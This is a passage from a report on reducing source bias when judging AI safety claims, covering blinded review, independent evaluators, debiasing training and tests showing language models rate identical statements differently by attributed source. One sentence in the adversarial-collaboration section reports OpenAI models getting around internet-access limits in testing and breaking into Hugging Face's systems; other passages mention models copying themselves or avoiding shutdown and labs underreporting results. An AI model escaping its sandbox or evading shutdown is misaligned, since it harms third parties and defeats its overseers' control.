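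In a trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers (*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, 1998). The 221 who replied noticed about two on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names. Shah cites another randomised trial from 1998, in which editors and authors judged the reviews to be equally good with and without names. Hiding names therefore probably doesn't help reviewers find flaws, and can only stop them from excusing a flaw in one author's paper that they would condemn in another's.

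### How often anonymity fails

Reviewers often find out who wrote a paper even when review is double-blind. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, asking whether they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said yes, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC, a conference on economics and computation. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, so the true share is uncertain. It may be higher, because reviewers who had searched had more reason to ignore the survey.

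Some reviewers come across a preprint without looking for it. About 8% of reviewers assigned ICML papers that were already online had seen them before. The figure was 10.9% for papers from the top ten institutions and 7.2% for the rest, so anonymity fails slightly more often for the authors whose names are most likely to sway a reviewer. At ITCS 2023, the theory conference that showed names only after the first review, Shah asked reviewers as they submitted that review whether they knew who the authors were. In the 451 reviews Shah analysed, 24% of reviewers knew, 19% thought they could guess, and 56% had no idea.

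Reviewers who know least about a topic may be the most easily swayed by authors' names. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) studied ICLR submissions for 2019 and 2020. When reviewers had low confidence in their assessment, papers by well-known authors scored higher if a preprint was online, and papers by little-known authors scored lower. Neither difference was significant among the most confident reviewers. Authors choose which papers to post, so this is only a correlation. If names do affect scores in this way, it would matter for AI safety claims, because few reviewers have much experience judging them.

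Language models make it easier to guess a paper's author. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors from the same field. The model put the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty researchers did the same task with five papers each and managed 11%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the model's lead over people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A reviewer also doesn't normally have a list that is certain to include the author. But the test used a model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

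ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, used to bar authors from posting or advertising preprints under their names from a month before the deadline until the reviews were done. It now lets them post at any time and gives priority to reviewers who don't know who the authors are. Authors no longer have to keep their results quiet for months, but the new policy depends on reviewers admitting when they know who wrote a paper.

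### Claims that cannot be anonymous

A company's report on its own unreleased model can seldom be made anonymous, because only the developer, or someone working with its permission, could have run the tests. Even with the name removed, the report will describe the company's internal tools, staff surveys and safety thresholds, and its scores will match those in a public announcement. Only a few companies could have trained the model. Reviewers also need to know that the people reporting the result could choose which tests to report, and hiding the name would hide this.

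Anonymity suits theoretical arguments and tests on publicly available models much better, and authors without an affiliation have the most to gain from it. Shah describes a policy at journals from the physics publisher IOP that let authors choose whether to hide their names. Authors hid their names on 22% of papers, and acceptance of papers by low-prestige authors rose by 5.6%. The most prestigious authors hid their names less often, though many still did. If none had, reviewers could have taken a missing name as a sign that the author had no reputation.

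STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has instead moved away from anonymous submissions. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 still provided for them. For 2027, authors must put their names on their papers, post them publicly before the deadline and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers. The organisers introduced these rules because AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and they want authors to stand behind their work. Naming authors also makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.

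Volume was another concern. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665, even with the limit of five. A paper's authors can also be a useful guide to its quality. According to ICLR, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the committee.

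STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how the rules affect prestige bias. The video is a particular risk because the organisers expect reviewers to use it mainly when they suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. Reviewers will probably suspect unknown authors sooner than famous ones. They could check whether their suspicions were fair by also watching the videos for a random sample of papers.

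For AI safety claims, the most useful part of STOC's approach is that the public can read exactly what the reviewers read. A company's safety report already carries its name, but the public version may omit the most important passages. Under a rule like STOC's, a company could still withhold dangerous details, but reviewers couldn't give it credit for evidence that the public will never see.

### Giving reviewers something to do with a disclosure

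Disclosure tells reviewers about authors' financial interests but doesn't hide their names. At the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, giving reviewers this information had no measurable effect. AI conferences often don't provide it at all. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author from a company, and that the share passed a third in 2024. The field's main association doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding a statement or checkbox at submission.

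A disclosure checkbox would reveal consulting fees and grants, but it would add little when the author's employer is printed under the title. Reviewers might make better use of a disclosure if it came with questions to answer. These questions could draw on the ways Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe companies skewing research.

A company can keep unwelcome results to itself, so reviewers should ask which other tests of the same risk it ran. Facebook employees reported that removing several key accounts had reduced hate speech. The company had presumably tried other interventions, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published study of one that failed. A company can also choose a metric that makes its product look better. When Twitter, now X, studied whether notes written by users slowed the spread of false posts, it counted sharing only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing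 had already happened. Reviewers should ask whether someone who hoped for the opposite result would have chosen the same metric.

With questions like these, suspicious reviewers look for particular faults and have less reason to lower every score a little. They can also record when the company refuses to answer. Nobody seems to have tested in a trial whether such instructions change reviews. The instructions would probably work best if the journal put the questions to the authors first, because reviewers can't find out by themselves what a company left unpublished.

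A good disclosure can answer some of a reviewer's questions in advance. *IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven AI systems for businesses, and all its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells systems that compete with some of those ranked. They disclose this and say that Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of the tests, that no vendor gave them credits or discounts, and that no vendor had a chance to reply before publication. They also acknowledge that readers can't prove the results wrong because the test questions are private. A reviewer can act on each of these points, for example by asking Iterate.ai's competitors to respond.

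### Scoring the methods first

Reviewers could also score the methods before they learn who made a claim, then separately record how strongly they believe the conclusion once they know the source. This keeps the source from influencing the methods score but lets it affect belief, where it may be good evidence.

ITCS 2023 came close to this, and few reviewers changed their scores once they saw the names. Shah's figures suggest that the names caused only some of those changes. Reviewers who had already known who the authors were changed their scores in 6 of 110 reviews (5.5%), and those who had no idea changed theirs in 19 of 254 (7.5%). The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

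The names did have one detectable effect. Reviewers could also revise their stated expertise, and 17 did. They tended to claim more expertise when the authors' institution fitted the verdict they had already given, such as a high score for a paper from a top university. The link was weak but statistically significant. Editors usually give more weight to reviewers who call themselves experts, so stated expertise should also be locked before the names appear.

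Nobody at ITCS reviewed papers with the author names visible from the start, so the conference can't show how much bias the delay in revealing them prevented. Most of the 200 people who answered Shah's survey wanted some form of anonymity, though they may not be typical of all participants.

A coarser scoring scale may also reduce the influence of prestige. Sun and colleagues found that the link between authors' prestige and acceptance weakened significantly after ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores (1, 3, 6 and 8) in 2020. Before the change, papers whose authors ranked ten percentiles lower in prestige had an acceptance rate about three percentage points lower. On a coarse scale, reviewers have less room to raise a score slightly for a name they admire. But the study compares one year with the next, and other things may have changed as well.

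Reviewers can make their scores easier to check by justifying each one with a quotation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for companies' safety policies, using fixed criteria with fixed weights. Anthropic's policy scored 50% on third-party replication of its evaluations, because the company promises to publish materials and consult experts but doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests. Readers who think the score is too harsh can use the quoted passages to argue against it. Choosing the criteria and weights still takes judgement, but the same ones apply to every company.

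### Reviewing a study before its results exist

Under results-blind review, which journals usually call a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Reviewers may still see the researchers' names, but they can't go easier on the methods for a result they like. This matters for AI safety because some reviewers distrust reassuring results from companies and others distrust alarming ones.

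Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but a 96% success rate is hard to explain without many unreported failures. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher on all 19 measures, most clearly on the rigour of the methods and analysis and only slightly on novelty. Neither study measured whether registered reports reduce the influence of authors' names.

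Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies can try out designs in private, so even a study with a publicly declared plan may use a design that had already given the answer the company wanted. An AI lab could run twenty versions of a safety test on an early copy of a model and register the version that the model passed. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could write the plan before the lab finishes training the model, using tasks the lab has never seen. The same approved plan could be used for several models, so reviewing it wouldn't delay every release.

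### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree jointly design tests meant to settle their dispute (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Each side has a reason to look for flaws in the tests that would favour the other, so readers depend less on the good faith of either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a project on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 experts who were worried about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, making forecasts and arguing online and by video, and the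 worried experts spent a median of 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the obstacle. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

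The two sides were closer on longer-term questions. The worried group put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent incident that may count as one, in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. That isn't the same as a model copying itself or avoiding shutdown, so it may not meet the requirements of the crux.

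For both groups, whether their peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux. People may reasonably learn from colleagues who have studied the evidence, but if everyone waits for everyone else, arguments from outside the group have little effect. Asking opponents to write down in advance what would change their minds doesn't solve this problem, but it makes it harder for them to dismiss the evidence later because of who produced it.

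The project's choice of participants is also questionable. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped pick the worried experts. Most of the sceptics were generalists. The result may show how these two groups argue more than how well adversarial collaboration works. The method also seems better suited to narrower disputes. For example, before anyone looked at the logs, Anthropic and a critic of its espionage report could have agreed on how to measure Claude's share of the work.

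### When an evaluator's independence is credible

If readers can't check a company's claim, an outside evaluator can do it for them. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which helps only if the evaluator would have reported a bad result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what is made public. Some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote such evaluations, so they have an interest in more being done, but each of their points about company control can be checked in the evaluator's contract.

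An evaluator who sees only what the company selects will tend to repeat its conclusions, so access is the first requirement. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks. The company could refuse a request only if it explained a specific reason for doing so. Evaluators also need enough time. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies have sometimes demanded results at very short notice.

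Payment is harder to arrange because a company can decline to rehire an evaluator or stop inviting one in. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, would help to start. No single company could then cut off an evaluator that displeased it. But all the contributors would still share an interest in reassuring results, so a body outside the industry should choose the evaluators and distribute the money. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm evaluations and build confidence in safety claims, which underplays their role in finding problems.

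The right to publish matters even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each competent evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If a company can commission five evaluations and release only the one it likes best, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it will have at least one report that misses the flaw. If the company must announce each evaluation when it begins, and the evaluators may publish whatever they find, the same five evaluations will almost certainly expose the flaw.

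Charnock and colleagues propose letting the company redact sensitive information on narrow grounds agreed beforehand. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR had some of these rights in its work at Anthropic, but Anthropic had a much broader power to redact any non-public information.

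Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn official recognition as independent verifiers, but doesn't require any AI company to use one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should apply only to the model version and use that the evaluator tested. Otherwise, a company could use the evaluator's reputation to reassure people about a model the evaluator never tested.

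Prestige can also affect who gets to check claims. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists model access, legal protection and institutional legitimacy as the conditions for an assessment to have any influence, and finds them unevenly spread. Researchers who probe a model without permission may lose access or face legal threats, so a well-known institute can safely run tests that an unaffiliated researcher can't. Legal protection for good-faith testing would let more people check claims, and reviewers would have less reason to rely on the few organisations that companies already give access to their models.

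### Data and code in place of trust

Releasing data and code can reduce the source's influence more than any of these arrangements can, because readers can check the work themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code behind the AI risk project and the participants' forecasts on each crux, under aliases. Anyone can recalculate how much a crux should narrow the gap, and disagree with the method, without knowing or trusting the forecasters. But readers can't tell from the files whether different sceptics would have given different answers.

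The same limit applies to safety tests. With the full logs of a test, an outsider can check whether the company counted its model's successes correctly, but not whether it ran other tests and left them out. Checking that requires a complete record of runs, which an evaluator inside the company can inspect more easily than the public.

Checking a sample is often enough. Suppose a report relies on thousands of logs and an evaluator checks 60 of them, chosen at random. If the company had misreported 5% of the logs, the chance that all 60 would match the report would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If all 60 match, that is good evidence that the company misreported fewer than 5% of the logs, regardless of how much anyone trusts it. The evaluator needs to choose the sample, because the company could leave out the misreported logs.

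Some material must stay private. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators publish as much as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details that would help people misuse AI, such as data on biological or cyber attacks. Publishing test questions also lets developers train their models on them, which ruins the test. An evaluator can release a few sample questions and give the rest to a second evaluator, so that at least one party without a stake in the result has seen everything.

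### A protocol for reviewing a lab's safety report

Suppose a lab reports that its new model can't break into a defended company network without human help, and offers fifty failed attempts as evidence. A review body could combine the procedures as follows. The probabilities are invented.

1. An editor chooses which claims to review by a rule set in advance, such as every claim that a model is below a danger threshold plus a random sample of other safety claims. The rule covers unaffiliated authors too.

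2. The editor writes the claim as one testable sentence, naming the model version and the conditions. Before reading anything else, each reviewer records how likely the claim is to be true. One reviewer says 0.60, which is odds of 1.5.

3. The editor sends out the methods without the results or names. Reviewers may guess which lab it is, but they don't know whether the result suits it. They score the methods against a fixed list, quoting the passage behind each score. They also estimate how likely fifty failures would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The reviewer says 0.8 and 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 8.

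4. The editor sends the results. Taking the report as honest and complete, the reviewer now has odds of 1.5 × 8 = 12, a probability of 0.92.

5. The editor reveals who ran and paid for the tests, and passes on the lab's answers about other tests it ran. Reviewers may correct their method scores, but the original scores stay on file. They then estimate the chance that the lab would have reported fifty failures even if the model were dangerous, for instance by making feeble attempts or omitting successes. The reviewer puts this at 0.3. The chance of the report if the claim is false becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, so the ratio falls from 8 to 2.6 and the probability to 0.79.

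6. An evaluator with the access and publishing rights described above checks a random sample of the logs, looks for unreported runs and repeats some of the attempts. If everything matches, the reviewer might lower the 0.3 to 0.05, which raises the probability to 0.90. The reviewer shouldn't also multiply by a new ratio for the repeated attempts, because they are mostly the same evidence again.

7. The review body publishes the method scores, all four of each reviewer's probabilities (0.60, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.90 in the example) and a list of what nobody could check. Once outsiders have tested the released model, it compares their findings with the probabilities. After enough reports, this record would show whether reviewers had been discounting each lab too much or too little.

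## Training people to judge claims more fairly

A review body can hide authors' names or reveal them later, but most people who judge AI safety claims read them alone, with the author's name visible. These readers can only change how they judge. Some kinds of training seem to reduce bias, though simply telling people to be fair does little.

### Why good intentions do so little

People notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 30 Stanford students in a psychology seminar how prone they and their average classmate were to eight biases. The students rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85 on a scale from 1 to 9. One of the eight was reactive devaluation, which is closely related to source bias and means thinking less of a proposal because the other side in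 a negotiation made it. The students thought they were significantly less prone to it than their classmates.

The students admitted to procrastinating and fearing public speaking at least as much as their classmates. Pronin and colleagues think people admit to the faults they can notice. Someone who puts off an essay knows it, but a reader who marks down a paper because of the company's name may just think the paper is weak.

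In another of their studies, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better. The next page explained that most people overrate themselves in this way, and asked whether the students' own ratings had been too flattering. Only 19 of the 79 said yes. Some of the other 60 were probably right, since about half of any group is better than its typical member. But if these students were typical of Stanford, at most about 45 of the 60 could have been right, so at least about 15 had shown the bias, read a description of it and then denied having it.

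Reviewers in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* trial also strongly believed they could correct for a conflict of interest once they knew about it, but knowing made no difference to their scores. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief and one of the trial's authors, says in Carnegie Mellon University's account of the trial that even experienced reviewers "usually cannot articulate a specific and effective approach". Reviewers who only resolve to be fair have the same problem, because they still have no specific method to follow.

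### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) tested a more specific instruction in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with firm views on capital punishment read evidence for and against it. People in this position tend to rate the study that agrees with them as better and to end up more convinced than before. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

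Telling people to consider the opposite corrected the bias better than telling them to be fair. The same was true in the other experiment, where participants tested their impressions of someone's personality. Giving people materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also helped, even without any instruction. A wish to please the researchers doesn't explain why considering the opposite worked better, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see.

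A reviewer could use the same question on a report that a lab's model failed fifty times to break into a network, asking whether the test would still seem well designed if all fifty attempts had succeeded. The participants had the question in front of them while they worked, so the experiments don't show whether people keep asking it unprompted. A journal can avoid this problem by printing the question on its review form.

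### Games, videos and a disguised test

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tried to produce a more lasting change with a single training session. They randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out particular biases. After each level, they get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their own choices were, and practice problems. The video explains the same biases with acted examples but gives no personal feedback.

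One experiment, which 243 people completed, covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and ignoring the situation). The other, with 238 people, used a second game and video about three other biases. Participants took bias tests, scored from 0 to 100, before the training, straight after it and again online weeks later.

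| Training | Fall in bias score straight after | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The first game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't taught. Straight afterwards, people who watched the video recognised and named the biases better than the players did (69 points against 59 in the first experiment), but their own answers remained more biased. Teaching reviewers what source bias is may therefore help them less than practice with feedback on their verdicts.

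Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. Several of the researchers had helped make the games. Independent analysts confirmed their results, but the tests may still have happened to suit the games. And since the participants knew their judgement was being tested, they may have been more careful than usual.

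Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, dealt with that last problem by disguising the test. They offered the first game to business students at HEC Paris, who chose their own sessions over a twenty-day period. In an ordinary class with a different teacher, the students also solved a business case about whether a racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the game.

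The researchers based the racing case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seemed inconclusive. Another showed the temperatures of the races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold, and that withdrawing from the race was the better choice. Readers of AI safety reports need to make the same comparison, because a list of alarming runs means little without the uneventful ones.

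Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The gap is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 25. Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to choose to race, but the percentages above give a reduction of about 19%.

The researchers didn't randomly assign students to the two groups. The trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of careful thinking, either because of the game or because more careful people signed up earlier. The effect remained when the analysis adjusted for these scores, and when it included only students who had played within a few days of the case. It is less certain how long the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had played about six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, but this group is too small to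 show whether they still did better than untrained students.

In their written answers, the trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it. A similar change might help a reviewer who expects spin from a company and therefore looks for signs of it. Training might also help reviewers avoid the fundamental attribution error, such as concluding from a redacted paragraph that a company is dishonest when it may only have been following security advice. These benefits are plausible, but the games didn't cover source bias, and nobody in these studies judged the same claim attributed to different sources.

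### Training journal reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a randomised trial with 609 reviewers for the *BMJ*. One group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. Everyone reviewed three papers into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors and five minor ones. They reviewed the first paper before the training, the second two or three months after it, and the third about six months later.

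On the second paper, reviewers who taught themselves found an average of 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who attended the workshop and 2.13 for the untrained group. The training also raised the quality of the reviews, but by less than the journal's editors would consider important. On the third paper, neither benefit was statistically significant. Over 80% of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

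One lasting change was that the self-taught group recommended rejection more often than the untrained group, by 92% to 76% on the second paper and 91% to 74% on the third. Rejection was the right verdict, because the researchers had deliberately put flaws in the papers. But without a good paper for comparison, nobody can tell whether the training made reviewers more discerning or only harsher. Harsher reviewers would be a problem if they were harsh mainly with sources they already distrusted.

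Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combines ten randomised trials up to April 2022 and concludes that training may improve peer review little or not at all. In its only result on detecting errors, reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. This result seems to come from the same *BMJ* trial, so it isn't independent confirmation.

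Longer training might do more. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in statistics and epidemiology wrote better reviews, though such people may differ in other ways. In a Berlin course lasting about 18 weeks, doctoral students review real *BMJ* submissions with a mentor. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* compared the work of 80 students before and after the course, so it can't separate the effect of the teaching from that of practice.

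None of this research measured source bias. Schroter's team removed the authors' names from the test papers, and Cochrane looked for outcomes such as errors found and agreement between reviewers. The case for using such training against source bias is therefore inferred from its effects on other biases. It is stronger for considering the opposite, which corrected people's tendency to judge evidence by whether they liked the result, than for general training in reviewing.

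### Lateral reading

Some training teaches people to rely more on who is speaking. In lateral reading, readers leave a web page almost immediately and search for what others say about its author or publisher. Researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers, who ignored most of the content of online articles and still identified misleading ones faster and more accurately than people who read carefully.

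*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in how to assess sources. On average, the training improved people's skills by 0.42 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Lateral reading worked best of the four approaches compared. The results varied so much that a new study of the same kind could find anything from a small harm to a large benefit. The studies measured skills such as telling credible sources from unreliable ones, which people can improve without getting better at judging a sound claim from a doubtful source.

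Lateral reading helps most when readers can't assess the content themselves. A layperson who sees an alarming post about an AI model learns more from finding out who wrote it than from studying its graphs. Lateral reading also helps readers uncover an author's undeclared interests and decide what to read when there is far too much.

A reviewer who can follow the methods would miss information by reading only laterally. For example, a lateral reader of AISLE's test of small open models would have learned that the startup sells competing security tools, but not that it had shown the models where to look.

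Lateral reading also favours famous sources. A search for a leading lab turns up press coverage, awards and university partners, while a search for an unaffiliated author may turn up nothing. A reader who treats the lack of results as a bad sign will dismiss the author without reading the work. Outside opinions may not be independent, since ten articles praising a lab can all rest on its own press release.

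Reviewers can avoid most source bias by judging the methods before they look up the author. Fendt and colleagues cite recent evidence that lateral reading training works better when it includes some assessment of the content.

### Swapping the label

The label-swap exercise applies "consider the opposite" to the source's name. The reviewer writes down a verdict and the reasons for it, then asks whether both would stand if the same claim came from a rival with the same kind of interest in the result. Anthropic and Google both sell AI models and gain when a model looks impressive, so swapping their names leaves the commercial motive unchanged. Replacing Anthropic with a government institute removes that motive, so a different verdict could be reasonable.

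Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting software flaws, based on its Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks and Opus 4.6 produced two. A reviewer might score the test 2 out of 5 and give the claim a probability of 0.40 because the flaws were already known, Anthropic ran the test itself, and Anthropic uses danger as marketing.

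The reviewer now imagines that Google had published the same figures about two of its Gemini models. The objection that the flaws were already known doesn't matter for either company, because the claim is only about exploiting flaws, not finding them. The objection that the company ran its own test applies equally to Google. The marketing objection counts against Anthropic alone only if it rests on something Anthropic has done and Google hasn't, such as publishing test results that outsiders could not reproduce, rather than on a general dislike of the company.

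The reviewer then does the same with AISI's name. These are the three invented verdicts:

| Name on the figures | Score for the test (out of 5) | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.40 |
| Google | 3 | 0.60 |
| AISI | 4 | 0.90 |

The test is the same in every row, so the score should be the same too. The exercise doesn't show whether 2, 3 or 4 is correct. To decide, the reviewer has to go back to the methods and consider what any report of this kind should contain, such as how many attempts each model had and who decided what counted as a working attack.

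The probabilities can differ, and the reviewer can calculate by how much. Suppose the reviewer thought the claim 50% likely before seeing the figures, and believes that any of the three sources would report such figures with probability 0.9 if the claim were true. If it were false, the reviewer believes a company would report them with probability 0.3 and AISI with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratios are then 3 and 9, which give probabilities of 0.75 for either company and 0.90 for AISI. These beliefs justify a gap of 15 percentage points between Anthropic and AISI, but the reviewer's gap was 50. The reviewer's 0.40 for Anthropic was also below the initial 50%, which means the reviewer treated evidence for the claim as evidence against it.

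An admirer of Anthropic can do the exercise with an unknown startup in place of Google. The startup's short record might justify giving its claim a lower probability, but not scoring the same test lower. The exercise won't reveal a problem in reviewers who are equally unfair to every company.

The exercise also depends on people guessing correctly how they would have reacted, which the bias blind spot makes doubtful. Reviewers made a similar guess in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* trial, where one group saw the authors' declarations and the other did not. After submitting their reviews, they estimated the score they would have given in the other group. The estimates averaged 2.67 and the real scores 2.69. This fits the trial's finding that the declarations had no effect, but John and colleagues warn that reviewers may be unable to make such estimates accurately and may simply have repeated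 their earlier scores.

The exercise depends less on introspection if a colleague scores a copy of the report with the source's name removed or changed. Two reviewers often disagree for other reasons, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but a consistent gap over a dozen reports would be hard to explain without the name. Reviewers working alone can also imagine a different result, which is closer to what Lord and colleagues tested. For example, a reviewer who called the test weak can ask whether they would have said so if Mythos Preview had produced only two working attacks, like the older model.

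A direct trial of the exercise would have to train half the reviewers and test whether the name on a claim shifted their scores less than it shifted the other half's. If a name normally shifts scores by 0.3 standard deviations and the training halves that effect, the trial would need about 5,600 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

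## AI models as reviewers

An AI model can review the same report a thousand times in an afternoon, with no memory of the previous reading, so a user can test whether its verdict changes with the name on the report. A trial with thousands of human reviewers is hard to arrange. Conferences already use models in reviewing. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers revised their reviews after feedback from a model.

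Only tests can show whether an AI model judges safety claims more fairly than human reviewers do. A model has no career to protect and no friends among the authors, but it learned from text written by people and picked up their habit of trusting some names more than others.

### The same text under different names

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. The models first wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others credited the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed AI model,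 or to one of the four models by name.

Without a source, each model's average agreement with each model's statements was above 90%. The models had written the statements themselves and tended towards positions that few readers would reject, so high agreement is unsurprising. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The fall was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points in Grok 2 and 2.6 points in o3-mini, while the 4.5-point fall in Mistral could have been chance.

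DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so simple national loyalty doesn't explain the pattern. Germani and Spitale think the models assume that people share their government's position, and then judge the statement from that position. The models' written explanations suggest this too. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's score for an argument for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the argument was attributed to an American. Differences in the speakers' reliability couldn't justify changes this large.

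Newer models can react similarly. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, summarises a preregistered test that used pairs of opposing arguments, two of them on American AI policy. Each argument appeared under two different sources, in separate requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.36 on average when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 under CODEPINK's name and 0.72 under College Republicans'.

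GPT-6 Sol penalised CODEPINK only for the argument that didn't fit the group, so it wasn't simply marking the group down. One written evaluation included a doubt that CODEPINK had really made that argument, which is sensible but has no bearing on how good the argument is. GPT-4o and a specialised evaluator called Jev reacted much less, and their gap between sources never changed by more than 0.05 from one argument to the other.

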